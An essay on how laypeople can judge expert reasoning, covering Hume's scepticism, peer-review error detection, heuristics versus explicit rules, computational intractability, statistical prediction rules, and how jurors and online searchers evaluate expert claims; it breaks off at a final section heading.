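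Hume didn't think anyone ends up believing nothing. He wrote that after an adjustment or two, the mind's action becomes "forc'd and unnatural", and further doubts no longer affect it. But he could find no error in the argument, and concluded that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason.

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, uses an example to find the error. A man has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if his answer is wrong. He remembers getting 95% of such equations right, so he should be willing to pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. He then checks the 95% against his old schoolwork and finds that the true figure is 97%. This is the kind of further check that Hume wanted, and it has made the man more confident. The philosopher Thomas Reid raised the same objection in the eighteenth century.

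Being unsure of an estimate is also no reason in itself to lower it. If the man thinks his success rate is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, his confidence in his answer should still be

0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.95

Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of something like a bet that pays only if four horses win four different races. Each extra race makes that bet less likely to pay. But repeated checks can be more like extra witnesses to a single event, whose agreement makes the event more probable. Some of Hume's readers have tried to defend his conclusion by multiplying the probabilities that each check is right, but this repeats C. I. Lewis's mistake of forgetting that a claim may be true even if the reason for it is false.

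Millican's main objection is that nothing obliges the man to keep doubting his estimates. Suppose he has often estimated his success rate before, and later learned that his estimates were always three points too high. He should then lower his 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance, though he still has no reason to change his answer to the equation. But he has no record of how well he judges his own estimates, so he has no basis for a further correction. Hume left the argument out of his 1748 *Enquiry*, and Millican suspects that Hume had seen the problem by then.

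Earlier in the same section, Hume gives examples of effective checking. A mathematician grows more confident in his proof each time he goes over it, and more so when his friends approve of it. The way merchants set out their accounts makes the accounts more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would. These checks work because they can reveal mistakes.

### Why experts find it hard to write the chain down

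So far the engineer's argument has been a list of twenty steps, but experts often can't produce a list a layperson could use. One reason is what *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* calls inferential distance, roughly the number of unfamiliar steps between what a speaker is saying and what a listener already accepts. The essay's example is a biologist who defends evolution by saying it is the simplest explanation. A physicist will find this a strong argument because she knows how often simple explanations have succeeded in science. Someone without that background finds the remark mildly interesting and thinks the biologist is arrogant for treating it as decisive, while the biologist thinks the listener is stupid.

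According to the essay, explainers typically go back one step when they need to go back two or more. It attributes this to our ancestors' life in small bands, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. That explanation is speculation, but the mistake itself is familiar. An engineer might tell the driver that the Fern Hollow rating was too high because the bridge's legs lacked working cross-bracing. If she doesn't follow, he might add that unbraced legs buckle more easily. But she may not know that a leg can bow sideways under a load too small to crush it, or why bracing helps. Each of these facts is easy to learn, but the engineer has known them for so long that he may not notice he is relying on them.

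Experts may also have skills that never consisted of steps. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on the risks of AI, illustrates this with AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. One part of the program searches through possible sequences of moves, which a person can read. Another part, a neural network, rates how promising a position looks. Its ratings depend on a huge number of past games, and it is extremely hard to explain how those games led to a particular rating. Kulveit thinks much of human mastery is similar. An experienced engineer may feel uneasy about a bridge without knowing which of the hundreds of bridges she has seen made her feel that way.

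Kulveit argues that pressing such people for reasons can do harm. They may come up with a respectable reason that had nothing to do with their judgement, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments. If someone refutes that reason, they may keep their belief, in which case the belief didn't depend on it. Or they may give up a good judgement because they defended it badly. In one of his examples, someone doubts that a certain person would benefit from a system for organising tasks. Asked why, she cites research she has seen on Twitter. When the other person replies that those studies are weak, she drops her objection, although it never depended on them.

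Kulveit thinks she should have said that she couldn't explain her doubt, but that it came from meeting about a hundred people on various courses, and that similar feelings had been right more than half the time. This would have given the other person a second-order reason, which he could then question. Being right more than half the time might not show any skill, for example. If the system fails for 60% of people, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 60% of the time.

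Kulveit offers examples rather than experiments. He thinks society would benefit from somewhat more openness about reasons, but he objects to demanding it from everyone all the time.

### How many errors do experts find?

The best argument for writing reasons down is that other people can then find the mistakes. Investigators could say exactly what was wrong with the Fern Hollow rating because the analysts had written down their assumptions. If the analysts had just felt that 26 tons was about right, investigators might still have shown that the limit was too high, but not where the analysts had gone wrong. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise needed a written argument to find a gap in. But readers have to notice the mistakes, and experts miss most of them.

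In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted this error, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject the paper.

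Some of the reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers*, a review of the evidence up to 2022, reports that in a single trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. According to ReimagineReview, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

These counts may understate what reviewers can do. One reviewer from a similar BMJ experiment reported in a letter to Times Higher Education listing three fatal flaws, then stopping and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted. That is a sensible way to review a hopeless paper, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers who failed to reject the papers found fewer errors than the rest. Readers may do even worse with errors that nobody planted. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of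 interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

A medical paper is not a twenty-step argument about a bridge, but the BMJ figures give a rough idea of what an expert's approval is worth. Suppose that a faulty argument contains one mistake, that a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding it, and that she never objects to a sound argument. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 67% to

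0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.71) ≈ 0.74

If three such reviewers worked independently and found no mistake, confidence that the argument is sound would rise to 85%. Real reviewers tend to catch the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that. It would be no evidence if the argument were obfuscated, meaning a long argument for a false claim in which nobody present can find the faulty step. If a layperson would notice a mistake only one time in twenty, reading the whole argument and finding nothing wrong gives her reason to raise her confidence only from 67% to 68%.

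## Is careful reasoning harder than following a rule of thumb?

A driver who checks a twenty-step argument about a bridge has a lot of work to do, and will probably miss the mistake if there is one. She might do as well with a rule of thumb, such as "trust the sign unless the bridge looks rusty". Psychologists call such a rule a heuristic, meaning a rule that reaches a judgement from a small part of the available information. Explicit reasoning sets out its steps so that another person could inspect them. Most people assume that explicit reasoning is harder than using a heuristic, but "harder" can mean three things:

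- it takes more computation
- it takes more skill
- it gives a person more chances to make a mistake

A ten-year-old can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, although it takes a hundred small multiplications and it is easy to make a mistake in one of them. A vet may see at a glance that a horse is lame, but only after years of practice. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. She watches the ball and adjusts her running speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant, which takes her to where the ball comes down. To calculate that spot, a physicist would need to know the ball's speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind.

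### The usual view

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", meaning they look for something good enough instead of the best. Someone buying a house might decide what would satisfy her and take the first house that meets that standard. Simon thought people do this partly because many problems are too big for anyone to solve perfectly. There is a best way to play chess, for example, but no person or computer can find it.

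In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made heuristics famous through experiments in which people who relied on heuristics broke the rules of logic or probability. Kahneman and Tversky often said that heuristics can also work well, but Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that nearly every experiment looked for failures. Many researchers came to see heuristics as a substitute for proper reasoning that saves effort but loses accuracy. If that is right, the driver should use a rule of thumb only when she is short of time.

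### How much computation would perfect reasoning take?

A common model of perfect reasoning is Bayesian inference, in which a person updates the probability of every claim as evidence comes in. Updating on one engineer's opinion takes a single multiplication. Updating gets harder when many uncertain claims affect each other. Corrosion in a bridge depends on its drains, the drains depend on maintenance, and maintenance depends on the city's budget. The budget also affects how often inspectors come. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such influences, with probabilities attached.

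Ten yes-or-no claims have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of true and false. Sixty claims have about 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 37 years to go through them. For a hundred claims, it would need about 40 trillion years. Some methods avoid listing every combination, but Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even getting the probabilities roughly right is NP-hard in general.

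A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other problems that nobody has yet solved quickly. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) explains how to prove that a problem is NP-hard. Suppose a parent has to schedule meetings, shopping and dental appointments. She finds an easy way to turn any scheduling problem into a map for her child to colour with three crayons, so that no two neighbouring areas match. She can also easily turn the coloured map back into a schedule. If the child could colour every map quickly, the parent could make every schedule quickly. Since scheduling is hard in general, colouring maps must be too. Nobody has proved that fast methods for these problems don't exist, but most computer scientists believe they don't, and call the problems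 intractable.

Cooper's result concerns the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) points out that some kinds of network are much easier than others. If each claim depends only on the next one, for instance, a person can work along the chain one link at a time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the video game Tetris as an example. Computer scientists have proved that some questions about Tetris are hard, but their proof uses sequences of blocks chosen to be hard, so it reveals little about the random sequences that players meet. Problems can also become easy when they are small. No computer could check every possible set of sentences for contradictions in a reasonable time, but a computer could easily check any set small enough for a person to keep in mind. Researchers rarely know how often the hard cases come up in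 ordinary life.

These results also apply to intuition. If a problem is NP-hard, an expert's brain can't solve every case of it quickly either, unless brains are exponentially faster than computers, which cognitive scientists can safely rule out, according to the encyclopedia. So Cooper's theorem means that everyone who deals with many connected uncertainties has to simplify, including the engineer with thirty years' experience. It doesn't show that reasoning in stated steps is harder than using intuition.

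Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A large jigsaw puzzle may take weeks, but anyone can see whether it is finished. The mathematician George Polya similarly thought that people need heuristics to find a proof and analysis to check it. This is encouraging for laypeople, but it doesn't help with every technical claim. If an engineer says that a bridge has a one-in-10,000 chance of falling this year, nobody can see at a glance whether the figure is right. Nobody knows a general shortcut for checking a probability worked out from a large network, so the checker may have to redo the whole calculation.

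### When a simple rule is more accurate

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one, even if thinking took no time or effort. Their best-known example is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. To use it to guess which of two towns has more inhabitants, people go through a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, stop at the first cue that only one of the towns has, and pick that town.

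Suppose someone knows the following about five towns:

| Town | Population | Top football team | Fast trains | University | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 500,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | 300,000 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 200,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | 100,000 | No | No | No | No |

She measures a cue's reliability by taking every pair of towns in which only one has the cue and counting how often that town is larger. Towns A and C have fast trains, and B, D and E don't, which makes six pairs. The town with fast trains is larger in five of them (C is smaller than B), so the cue's validity is 5/6, or 83%. The football team has a validity of 100%, and the university and the cathedral have 67% each.

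Now she has to compare two new towns. X has fast trains and nothing else on the list. Y has a university and a cathedral but no fast trains. Neither has a top football team, so she moves on to the trains, picks X and stops. If she had counted cues, she would have picked Y by two to one.

She could also weigh all the cues. If they are independent, the trains favour X by 5 to 1, while the university and the cathedral each favour Y by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 4 in favour of X, so she has done more work to reach the same answer. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss say that take-the-best suits situations like this one, where validity falls steeply from each cue to the next. If the university and the cathedral each had a validity of 75%, they would outweigh the trains and favour Y by 9 to 5 overall, and take-the-best would pick the wrong town more often than not.

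Gigerenzer and Brighton report that across 20 sets of real data, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best weight for each cue. One set was used to predict which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for regression. Even counting cues without weights beat regression. Gigerenzer's team had asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, and they typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

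Regression did fit the data it had learned from better than the simple rules did. To explain why it predicted worse, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

People who learn a prediction method from different samples of past cases can make different predictions. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A method that considers everything can have no bias and still predict badly, because it also learns patterns that appear in its sample only by chance.

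Suppose two people predict how many days a bridge repair will take. One uses a formula with eight facts about each repair, and its predictions are right on average. The other uses a single fact, and her predictions are off by two days on average. The table gives invented but realistic errors, in squared days, on the assumption that variance is inversely proportional to the number of past repairs.

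| Past repairs | Eight facts: bias² + variance + noise | One fact: bias² + variance + noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 + 32 + 9 = 41 | 4 + 8 + 9 = 21 |
| 40 | 0 + 8 + 9 = 17 | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| 160 | 0 + 2 + 9 = 11 | 4 + 0.5 + 9 = 13.5 |

The single fact gives better predictions until there is plenty of data. Gigerenzer and Brighton found something similar when they fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days.

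In the five-town example, if town D had fast trains and town C did not, the validity of the fast-train cue would fall from 83% to 67%. Someone who weighs the cues needs good estimates of every cue's validity, and five towns are too few to provide them. Take-the-best uses only the order of the cues, and counting uses only the direction in which each one points, so a small sample does less damage.

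It is less clear how well the simple rule does against strong rival methods. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods. Take-the-best did as well or better with small samples but worse with large ones. Henry Brighton replied that they had tested the methods partly on the same cities the methods had learned from, which favours whichever method memorises best. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe an artificial environment in which it does worse than a more complex version of itself, even though it has no bias there.

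In all these contests, the researchers had already chosen sensible cues. Ignoring most of the information works well only if someone has found out which part to keep, and a layperson judging a bridge doesn't have that help. She may notice rust on the railings, which hardly matters, and never think to look at the foot of a leg.

### Who finds the right rule?

Gigerenzer calls the mind's collection of heuristics an "adaptive toolbox" and thinks evolution and learning have matched the tools to the situations people face. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, proved that finding an adequate toolbox is itself NP-hard. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) simplified and extended the proof in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*.

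In the model, an environment is a list of situations, each with some events present, others absent, and some actions that would be satisfactory. A heuristic is a short list of instructions such as "if he smiles, trust him". A toolbox contains several heuristics and another for choosing among them. Its score is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. With ten actions and 40 events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. The search could still be fast if there were a clever way to do it without checking every toolbox, but the proof shows that no fast method always works, assuming that NP-hard problems have none.

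The problem stays NP-hard for any minimum score above zero, however low. It also stays NP-hard when a good toolbox is certain to exist, or when there are only two actions to choose from. Adapting a good toolbox after one aspect of the environment changes is NP-hard too. Iris van Rooij, who worked on both papers, said in *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), a press release from Radboud University, that supporters of heuristics had "lost their lead" over rival theories of rationality.

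That seems fair as long as neither side uses worst-case results selectively. Gigerenzer and colleagues have dismissed Bayesian models of the mind because Bayesian inference is NP-hard, and the same standard would count against the toolbox. But the hardest environments may never have arisen during evolution, just as Tetris players don't face the hardest sequences of blocks. Rich and colleagues say their result leaves the toolbox theory incomplete, not refuted, and suggest that the world may be "friendly" in some way nobody has yet explained.

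Lieder and Griffiths (2020) try to reconcile the two sides in *Resource-rational analysis*. They propose that people make the best use of limited computing power, so a good decision method balances the quality of its decisions against the time and effort of thinking. On this view, heuristics can be perfectly rational. Suppose the right decision is worth £100, and looking up one more cue would raise the chance of making it from 75% to 80% but take £3 worth of time. The cue is worth £5, so the decision-maker should look it up. If the next cue would also take £3 worth of time but only raise the chance to 82%, it is worth £2 and she should stop.

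Gigerenzer and others object that working out the ideal amount of thinking is harder than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people seldom need to work it out, because evolution has mostly done so for them. Rich and colleagues showed in 2020 that this moves the difficulty to evolution, which would again have to solve an NP-hard problem. Resource-rationality also explains only part of Gigerenzer's evidence, because take-the-best would still have beaten regression in the 20 comparisons if looking up cues had been free.

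A layperson can use a rule that someone else has tested instead of searching through 10⁸⁶ toolboxes. But she then needs to know whether the rule fits her case, and she usually has to trust someone else about that.

### Explicit rules that anyone can follow

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of trained clinicians with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did surprisingly well. Bishop and Trout review the later evidence in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. A statistical prediction rule is a formula that combines a few cues, often by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. In 1996 William Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies in which people and formulas predicted outcomes for the same cases, such as which patients would recover or which parolees would break their parole. The formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, the people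 were better in 8, and the rest were about even. The formulas never had more information than the people, and sometimes had less.

One of Bishop and Trout's favourite rules predicts whether a couple will say they are happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. In one study of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples fought more than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did, so the rule would have been right about 40 couples.

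Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula can beat the expert it imitates. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and made a formula to copy each psychologist's judgements. Of the 29 formulas, 26 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. One explanation was that a formula doesn't get tired or distracted, so it applies the expert's own method more consistently. But Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas with random weights, ensuring only that each factor counted in the right direction, and these also beat the experts. They concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

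One complaint is that these tests are unfair to experts, who can also use impressions that don't fit into a formula. Bishop and Trout reply that, in studies, such impressions often made people's judgments worse. People who select students or employees, for example, judge candidates less accurately from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone.

Most of this evidence is about predicting people's behaviour, which is hard for everybody, and it may not apply to steel. Formulas also miss any factor that nobody thought to include. Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on most Friday evenings, but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken.

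Still, a formula of this kind may suit a layperson better than intuition. It takes more steps, but she needs no special skill to follow it, and someone else can check her calculations.

Good intuition is much harder to get. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that trusting a person's intuition depends on whether the environment is regular enough to predict and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting is fairly regular, while the future prices of individual shares are close to unpredictable. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as poker does.

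*Expertise*, a chapter on decisions in business, uses these conditions to explain Meehl's findings. In most of the fields where formulas beat experts, the experts had little regularity or feedback to learn from. Admissions officers don't usually learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, and judges don't quickly find out what happened to the people they paroled. An experienced bridge inspector may have an excellent feel for where rust will be, since she can scrape off the paint and look. She has much less chance to develop a feel for which bridges will collapse, because hardly any do. A driver gets no feedback on either, so she has little reason to trust her sense that a bridge looks solid.

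### Can small steps replace long thought?

Some problems take one person days of thought, and it isn't obvious that anyone could split that thinking into small explicit steps. AI safety researchers have argued about this because of a proposal called iterated distillation and amplification. It would break a hard question into pieces, give each piece to a separate worker (a person or a copy of an AI system), and train a new system to imitate the combined result. In some versions, each worker sees only a very small piece.

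In one online discussion of the proposal, a participant who admitted to liking explicit reasoning more than most people do said that the proposal has a serious problem if a group reasoning explicitly can't match one person's long intuitive thought, even with enormous resources. If the group can, the method may take a lot of resources, but it should be easier to predict and understand than intuition. The other participant hoped this was right, but said that the field badly needed worked examples.

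The hopeful participant became less sure after more thought. The pieces would be so tiny that connecting them would take a huge amount of structure. The system might have to invent advanced theories of how to weigh outcomes, and people might barely understand these theories even after a very long explanation.

Both were speculating, but the doubt seems reasonable. A child doing long multiplication can learn why the hundred small products add up to the right answer, because the plan fits on one page. If the plan takes thousands of pages, someone could check every small step and still not know whether together they answer the question.

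### Refusing to be argued into things

A layperson who knows she can't judge an argument may decide not to let it change her mind. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his own theories, and thought he was obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right too, and so did the replies to them. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Each had a different explanation for Noah's flood, such as the fall of Atlantis, a change in the earth's orbit, a meteor or a lost Ice Age civilisation, and each seemed to have nearly proved it. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and went back to believing the professors.

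Anyone can use this test. If a person has found each of five incompatible theories convincing, at least four of them are false, so she was wrong in at least 80% of those cases.

Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for his policy. If false claims convince a reader as often as true ones, her being convinced is no evidence that a claim is true. If she thought a strange claim about history had a 1% chance of being true, she should stay at 1% even after an argument convinces her. If false claims convinced her only half as often as true ones, she should move to about 2%. A reader with so little ability to tell good arguments from bad loses almost nothing by ignoring them, and doing so protects her from swindlers, who can be very persuasive.

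Like take-the-best, the policy is a heuristic that ignores some information, and whether it works depends on where people use it. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and uses the policy only in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments, though he thinks people who are easier to out-argue should use it much more widely. He also admits that people follow it by rejecting whatever sounds weird to them, and in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Because the policy preserves people's existing beliefs, it helps only those who started with good ones.

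He goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that an unorthodox argument was right. His Bayesian reasoning justifies staying at 1%, not going to zero. It also applies only to how convincing an argument feels. If the argument includes a prediction she can check, such as the date of an eclipse, she can still learn a lot from the result.

The policy does the most harm when the orthodox view is wrong. Suppose that in 2006 someone had told a driver in Minneapolis that engineers were leaving gusset plates out of their load ratings. This would have sounded like a crank's theory because it accused a whole profession of the same oversight. Under Alexander's policy, she would have nodded and changed nothing. The I-35W bridge fell the following year. Alexander accepts that his policy can do this kind of harm. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments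 are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is false.

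## How well do laypeople judge expert claims on their own?

Alexander's policy suits readers who can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but it keeps readers who can from using that ability. Which kind of reader most people are matters in court, because jurors regularly have to decide whether to believe an expert witness. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand called this arrangement absurd. He argued that jurors hear from experts because they lack the relevant knowledge, so they aren't equipped to choose between two experts who contradict each other.

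### Should experts teach jurors or tell them the answer?

In 1993 the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller described expert testimony as a choice between education and deference. An expert who educates jurors explains the subject until they can draw their own conclusion, which gives them first-order reasons. If jurors defer, the expert only has to state his conclusion and show that he deserves their trust.

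Allen returned to the question in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* (1994). He accepted that educating jurors could take months in some trials. But some cases that involve no science also take months to explain, and courts don't let juries hand those decisions to an outsider. He saw no obvious reason to treat science differently, and thought jurors could learn to understand all but a very few subjects.

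Jurors may not need to learn the whole subject. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* compares them to Dr Watson, who is astonished when Sherlock Holmes deduces from Watson's hand that he won't be investing in South African gold. Watson couldn't have made the deduction himself, but he can judge each step once Holmes lists them, starting with the chalk on Watson's fingers after a game of billiards. In the same way, jurors can check whether the facts an expert relies on are true and whether the expert's conclusions follow from them.

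The course's example of a faulty inference is the English case *R v T*, in which an expert compared shoe prints from a crime scene with the defendant's trainers. He used likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the defendant's shoes left the prints than if other shoes did. According to the Open University, the damage visible in the prints didn't match the trainers, but the expert gave this a ratio of 1, meaning it favoured neither side. The ratio should have been below 1; a ratio of 0.5, for example, would have halved the odds that the defendant's shoes left the prints. Someone with no knowledge of shoes can follow that objection, but the jury couldn't raise it because the expert had left his ratios out of his report. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

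Other scholars propose that courts stop asking juries to assess the science. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, calls laypeople "epistemically incompetent" to make expert judgements. According to the sociologist Robert Evans, jurors under this proposal would work out what, if anything, the relevant experts agree on, and a court would instruct them to accept it. Cheng, Currier and Hampton (2023), in *Embracing Deference*, describe this as changing the question courts ask. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, welcome the proposal as one of the most constructive criticisms of the present American system.

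The new question is easier, but answering it doesn't always decide the case. Toxicologists may agree that a chemical can cause cancer but have no collective view on whether it caused a particular worker's cancer. A jury that followed the consensus would also have accepted load ratings that ignored gusset plates.

### Can jurors recognise a bad study?

The case for deference depends partly on how badly jurors do without it. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 people who were eligible for jury service a summary of an invented trial about sexual harassment at work. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men treat women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and then a woman who didn't know which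 they had seen interviewed them. The researchers wrote three flawed versions:

- In the version without a control group, every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was nobody to compare them with.
- In the version with a confound, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another woman interviewed the rest. Any difference between the groups might have come from the interviewers.
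- In the version with experimenter bias, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, which could have affected how she treated him or what she noticed.

A missing control group was the only flaw that led participants to rate the evidence and the expert lower than in the sound version. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, repeated the test with 223 Californians and a different trial, in which a man was accused of abusing his stepdaughter. The defence expert had studied whether misleading questions distort children's memories of a medical examination. This time the confound was that children who got neutral questions were asked only about central details, such as what the medical student did, while those who got misleading questions were asked only about peripheral ones, such as what the room looked like. Afterwards,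 participants chose between two descriptions of the study, which tested whether they had registered the feature that made it flawed.

| Version of the study | Chose the correct description | Average rating of the evidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | not reported | 4.85 |
| No control group | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound | 86% | 4.28 |
| Interviewer knew the expected result | 90% | 4.32 |

Nearly everyone had taken in the facts, but many seem to have lacked the rule that makes those facts a problem, which is that two groups should differ only in the thing under test. The driver had the same trouble with the engineer's assumption that the lorry was a single load.

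Jurors may well have felt that something was slightly wrong with the confound and the interviewer's knowledge. Their ratings fell by 0.57 and 0.53 points respectively, about half as much as the 1.08 points for the missing control group. McAuliff and Duckworth concluded that jurors were insensitive to both flaws because these ratings weren't significantly below the rating for the sound study. That conclusion is a little too harsh, since only about 50 to 60 people read each version and a real drop of that size could easily miss significance. Still, jurors penalized the confound too little, because a confound can ruin a study as thoroughly as a missing control group.

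Judges don't seem to do better. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, American federal judges have had to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In a survey that McAuliff and Duckworth describe, only 5% of state judges clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, which is one of the factors judges should consider under *Daubert*. In an experiment, 17% of judges would have admitted a sound study, compared with 11% for a study without a control group, 17% for one with a confound and 24% for one with a biased experimenter. These differences were small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the judges were keeping out the flawed studies.

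Laypeople also may not act on a weakness they notice. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts didn't consistently reflect the difference.

Laypeople judge expert claims better when someone points out the flaw. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had mock jurors hear one expert with strong research and one with weak research. Jurors who heard a lawyer attack the weak research as well as the experts' credentials were more likely to side with the expert who had strong research than those who heard only about credentials. Jurors who enjoy hard thinking also did better.

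The jurors then deliberated in groups. Groups were more likely to reach the verdict that the strong research supported when the jurors who already favoured it spent more of their time discussing the experts' credentials and less discussing the research. Salerno and colleagues had suspected that this might happen, because a juror who can't follow an argument about method may still accept one about qualifications. Some jurors therefore probably reached the better verdict for a reason that would have persuaded them equally well to accept a bad study by a famous professor.

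### When a text is easy to read

Most people learn about science from articles written for laypeople, which are clearer than court testimony. In experiments published in 2012, Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues studied how this clarity affects readers' judgement. They gave laypeople short arguments for medical claims, in versions that were either easy to understand or full of technical terms. Readers of the easy versions were more likely to accept the claims and more willing to rely on their own judgement about them instead of wanting an expert's advice.

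The researchers had written those texts themselves, so in 2017 they used real articles. Laypeople again agreed more with claims in articles for the public than with claims in articles for experts, and felt more confident in their judgements. The researchers call this the "easiness effect".

Readers may be right to agree with a clear article, since the claim may be true and they may have understood the reasons for it. But the article's clarity doesn't make them need experts any less, because a writer usually makes an article easier by leaving things out, as the engineer left out the weight of the 20-metre bridge. Readers of easy articles may be falling for something like the illusion of explanatory depth, except that someone else has supplied the explanation.

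### When people search for themselves

A reader who distrusts an article can look for others, and teachers often tell students to do so. Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments, published in 2023. In the first, about 3,000 Americans judged news articles that had appeared within the previous two days, while professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before they answered. Those participants were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. (This is a relative increase, not 19 percentage points.)

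The effect appeared again when the same people judged an article before and after searching. It also appeared when the articles were months old, so a delay in fact-checking doesn't fully explain it. Aslett's team recorded some participants' searches and the results. When people searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. The words in a made-up headline appear mostly on sites that repeat the story, so searching for them turns up what looks like confirmation. Goldman's argument about agreement applies here, because the searcher has counted several copies of one source as independent sources.

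Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from obscure sources. Part of the effect may be that people trust almost any story more once they find it in a second place.

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to study the site itself, and many wrongly trusted sites that looked professional or had scholarly references. The fact-checkers soon left the site to find out who ran it. They did better by asking whether the source was trustworthy before asking whether its claims were true, although their advantage may also have come from years of practice.

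Sedona Chinn and Ariel Hasell surveyed the same Americans in December 2020 and March 2021 about their attitudes to research, rather than their skill at it. People who thought more highly of "doing your own research" in the first survey tended to trust science less and hold more false beliefs about Covid-19 in the second, even after accounting for their initial beliefs. This shows that the attitude comes before some of the change in belief, but not that research caused the change. Chinn and Hasell measured support for the slogan, and many of its supporters may do very little research. Distrust of official sources could produce both the attitude and the false beliefs.

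### A task on which laypeople beat chance

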